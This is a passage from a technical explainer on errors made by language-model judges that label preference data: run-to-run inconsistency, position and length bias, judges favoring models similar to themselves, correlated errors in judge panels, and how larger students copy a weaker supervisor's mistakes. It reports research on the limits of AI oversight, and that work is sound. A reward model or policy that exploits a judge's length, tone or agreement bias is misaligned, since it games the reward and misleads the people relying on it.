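In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at a temperature of 1, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so ordinary pairs would probably produce fewer reversals. The order of the responses also changed between trials, so position may have caused some of the reversals. A majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. Rewording the instructions without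 changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Repeating a single prompt would not detect this sensitivity to wording.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. If there were two possible verdicts and every pair were equally difficult, *f* would be about 15%. Norman and colleagues found the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 more than 95% reliable on repeated questions, but they ran every judge at temperature 0, where answers barely vary. A developer who labels at a higher temperature should therefore measure consistency at that temperature.

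Swapping the order of the two responses reveals a bias that repeating the question in the same order misses. A judge that picks the same response in both orders picks each position once. Qwen's position bias of 0.192 therefore means that it chose the same position both times on at least 38% of pairs, provided it rarely declared a tie. Shuffling the order turns this bias into random errors but doesn't recover the information lost to the bias.

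A judge can give the same labels every time and still be wrong. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same responses three times at temperature 0 and gave identical scores to 94% of them, but its agreement with a second judge was only 0.627 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. Repeatable errors can also be random across pairs, as with the judge that always picks the first of two shuffled responses.

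### Regressing the errors on features

To find out whether errors follow a feature, the developer needs gold labels on a sample of pairs, from people or from a much stronger judge. For each pair, the developer also records how the worse response differs from the better one in length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user's stated view. A logistic regression then estimates

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \alpha + \sum_k \theta_k\,\big[f_k(\text{worse}) - f_k(\text{better})\big]$$

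If the judge follows the biased-judge formula from the section on consistent bias, θ<sub>*k*</sub> is its bias toward feature *k*, and α is the negative of the true margin. For the length feature, the regression would give a θ of 0 for Judge R and 3 for Judge S.

The sign of each difference matters. A regression on the absolute difference in length could show that errors are more common when lengths differ, but not whether they favor the longer or the shorter response.

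A few hundred gold labels are enough to catch a strong bias. Suppose the worse response is one unit longer in half of the sampled pairs and one unit shorter in the rest, and the judge errs 20% of the time. The standard error of θ is then about 0.11 with 500 gold labels and 0.18 with 200. Pairs of equal length provide no information about θ, so the developer should sample pairs that differ in length. Testing many features produces false positives, because one in 20 harmless features will look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

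Differences in difficulty can look like bias. Suppose the longer response is better by a margin of 2 in some pairs, and the shorter response is better by a margin of only 0.5 in the rest. An unbiased Bradley–Terry judge would err on 12% of the first group and 38% of the second. The regression would give a θ of 0.75 for length, although the judge has no preference for it. To reduce this problem, the developer can have several people vote on each pair and add the closeness of the vote to the regression.

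Correlations with the judge's verdicts, such as those in the table, are harder to interpret because they don't take the correct answer into account. Norman and colleagues found length correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges and concluded that length bias has become small. But if the longer responses in a dataset are usually worse, an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate negatively with length, and a correlation near zero would indicate a preference for length. The result also comes from a single set of instructions, and the study didn't test formatting, tone or agreement with the user.

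Human labels have biases too, so a regression against them can't detect a preference that the judge shares with the labelers. *Your LLM Judge may be biased* notes this limit of human checks. For example, a judge that shared the MultiPref labelers' preference for long answers would appear to have no length bias. Gold labels from a stronger language model have the same weakness for any bias that the two models share.

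### Pairs that differ in one feature

Matched pairs, like those that Bharadwaj and colleagues built, remove much of the difficulty problem. The developer asks the judge to compare, in both orders, two versions of a response that differ mainly in one feature, such as how confident they sound. If the judge reports probabilities, their log-odds estimate the total reward for the feature, and votes from people show how much of that reward is justified. Yes-or-no verdicts show only whether the judge rewards or penalizes the feature.

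When a developer makes a matched pair by rewriting a response in a different tone, the rewrite can also change its length or content. A bias may also be larger or smaller in ordinary pairs, where the judge has other reasons to choose, than in matched pairs. Matched pairs test only the features that the developer thought of.

The movie-review experiment with Llama 2 shows how easily people miss a feature. At first, the researchers didn't think to look for a preference for the letter B, because people don't seem to have one. When they replaced the letters with "(P)" and "(N)", accuracy on the balanced dataset rose from about 58% to 86%. But the model classified 75% of positive reviews correctly, compared with 96% of negative ones, so another preference may have remained.

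### Features nobody listed

A judge can also favor responses that resemble its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade other models' written answers to difficult test questions. They measured how similar each judge was to each graded model by how much their mistakes overlapped beyond chance. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the graded model's true accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The judges were grading correctness, but a similar preference could affect labels on pairs whose responses come from two different models. Checking the labels only for biases toward length, format, tone and agreement would miss it.

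The developer can also test for systematic error without knowing what causes it. They train one model to predict the judge's verdict from the gold label alone and another to predict it from the gold label and the text of both responses. If the text improves predictions on new pairs, something in the responses affects the verdict. But the text may help only by showing which pairs are difficult, so the developer should also check whether the predicted errors favor one kind of response.

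This test needs far more gold labels than a regression on four features, and it can still miss a bias. A weak predictor would not pick up subtle features, and a rare feature might not appear in the sample. A policy trained against the reward can later make that rare feature common, so it is still useful to compare the policy's outputs with the reference policy's after training.

### What averaging removes

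A developer who finds many errors may add more judges and take a majority vote. Three independent judges that each err on 20% of pairs give a wrong majority when exactly two err or when all three do:

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

The error rate falls to 10.4%. If all three err on the same pairs, it stays at 20%.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine large models from seven families on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula converts this into a number of effective independent votes:

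$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is their average correlation. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.3.

In a simple model, each judge on a panel errs on 20% of pairs. All the judges give the same verdict on 44% of the pairs and vote independently on the rest, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.44.

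| Judges voting | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.44 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.6% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 9.9% | 20% |

In Kohli's test, the panel was right on 92.7% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 95.5%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy didn't improve the panel's result. A developer needs gold labels to identify the best judge, but with them may do better to use that judge alone than to add weaker ones.

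Majority voting can also strengthen a bias that the judges share, even if they choose independently. Suppose each judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and the majority of 11 picks it 75% of the time. The same happens when a developer asks one judge 11 times. Voting strengthens the judges' true preferences in much the same way, so its effect on close pairs resembles a higher β. Averaging the judges' probabilities instead of counting votes leaves the preference for length at 60%.

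### Correlated errors across language models

Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar errors, in a study of 130 models.

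Studies in other areas have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

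Asking judges to reason before answering may not help. On language inference questions, where models decide whether one sentence follows from another, Kohli found that step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation among the judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Judges' errors can be correlated without being systematic. The judges may all fail on the same difficult pairs without favoring any kind of response, and their majority labels would then resemble those of one judge with random errors. Wrong gold labels also raise the correlation, because all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong on the same pairs. In Kohli's preference test, all nine judges tended to favor the response in the first position, which may account for some of the correlation. To find out whether a panel's remaining errors are systematic, the developer has to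 run the same regression on the majority labels.

### What a larger model learns from a smaller judge

The model that trains on the labels may be larger than the judge and know more. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. The supervisor performed worse than the larger model did when trained on correct labels, and they measured how much of that gap the student closed. On language classification tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor usually closed about half of the gap. On preference data for ChatGPT's reward models, students closed only about 10%.

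In an appendix, the researchers tested how the pattern of errors affects the student. They converted science questions into lists of numerical features and trained simple linear classifiers on them. Each supervisor could use only the first part of the list, while the student could use all of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. Students trained on these labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. The researchers then made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, and students trained on those became much more accurate than the labels.

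A third condition combined both kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used the first 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the supervisor's consistent mistakes. With enough labels, any model that can't memorize them will average out random errors, even if it is no more capable than the judge.

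Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on labels with equal error rates but different patterns of error. When the errors were random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts instead, the student learned the errors quickly, faster than it learned a real small model's errors. In the most extreme test, they wrote the small model's verdict into each prompt, so the student only had to copy it. The student then closed about 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% in the original tasks.

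A small model's natural mistakes were harder to copy. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. The larger ones still learned some of the errors, and on the preference data, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisor often rose and then fell during the first pass.

### Similarity between supervisor and student

Goel and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict the student's gain before training. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 classification tasks. They used the measure of similarity from their judging experiment:

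$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the two models' answers agree, computed from their probabilities, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means they agree no more than their accuracy implies.

The less similar the supervisor and student were, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models, since controlling for it weakened the correlation to −0.35. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only a correlation, because they couldn't change a model's similarity without changing its abilities.

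They then split the test questions by which models answered correctly. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it avoided many of its supervisor's errors. On questions where the reverse was true, that student was right 42.2% of the time, so it also learned things that training on correct labels had not taught the other student. A student has less to learn from a supervisor similar to it, and is less likely to avoid an error that it would have made itself.

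### Which errors a student can undo, in theory

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves more exact results for linear models. The teacher fits a linear model to noisy data using ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ that keeps the weights small. The student then fits a ridge regression to the teacher's predictions on new inputs. The best penalty for the teacher is σ²*d*/*n*, where σ² is the variance of the noise, *d* the number of features and *n* the number of examples.

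If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, the student cannot have a lower error than the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is below it, the student can have a lower error with a suitable penalty, although a student with more features than training examples must also meet an additional condition. With σ² = 1 and half as many features as examples, the threshold is 0.5.

If the teacher's penalty is too small, the teacher fits some of the noise in its data, and the student can shrink those chance errors. If the penalty is too large, the teacher's weights are already too small, and a student that shrinks them further adds to the error. The comparison with preference labels is loose, because the theorem is about prediction error, while a developer training a policy can compensate for uniformly small rewards by raising β.

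In a nonlinear version of the problem, the target combines an easy feature specific to the task with a harder one that many tasks share. A teacher that can't learn the hard feature can still teach the easy one, and a student that learned the hard feature in pretraining keeps it. In earlier theory that Moniri and Hassani review, Xue and colleagues relate the student's gain over its teacher to the overlap between what the teacher failed to learn and what the student already knows. Medvedev and colleagues show that a student much wider than its teacher must stop training early to benefit.

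Under these theories, the student has an advantage where it already knows something that contradicts the teacher's error. Knowing more science might help it reject a wrong physics answer, but wouldn't obviously help it reject a preference for longer explanations of the right answer.

### Are length and tone easy to copy?

A preference for length is probably among the easiest errors for a larger model to copy, because recognizing length takes no special knowledge and the same rule applies to every pair. Tone is more complex, but language models are good at telling confident wording from hesitant wording, and larger models are probably better at it. A small judge's factual mistakes depend on what that particular model misunderstands, so a larger model would have to learn many unrelated exceptions to reproduce them.

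The two kinds of error may be related. A small judge that can't tell which answer is correct could choose based on length or how confident each answer sounds, which would produce errors that a larger model can easily copy.

The experiments on planted preferences support this for preference labels. In Ferrara and colleagues' test with names in signatures, the 8-billion-parameter policy learned the labelers' bias as fully as the 0.5-billion-parameter policy did. But a name doesn't affect the quality of an answer, so the larger policy could adopt the bias without giving worse answers. The two policies were also fine-tuned with different methods.

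The evidence on weak supervisors is less direct. Burns and colleagues' long-prompt test used classification, so it involved the length of questions rather than responses. Goel and colleagues also tested only classification. The poor result on ChatGPT's preference data fits the idea that students copy a small judge's biases, but Burns and colleagues improved that result by first fine-tuning the student on the text without labels. This suggests that the result was poor partly because the student didn't readily represent what the labels measured.

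A direct test would use two flawed versions of a set of gold preference labels. Researchers would flip 20% of the labels at random in one version, and flip the same number in the other, choosing the pairs in which the worse response is longer by the most. They would then train reward models of several sizes on each version and compare their accuracy on new pairs in which the shorter response is better. If copying is as easy as the argument above suggests, larger models would recover from the random flips but do no better than small ones on the length-based flips, and might do worse.
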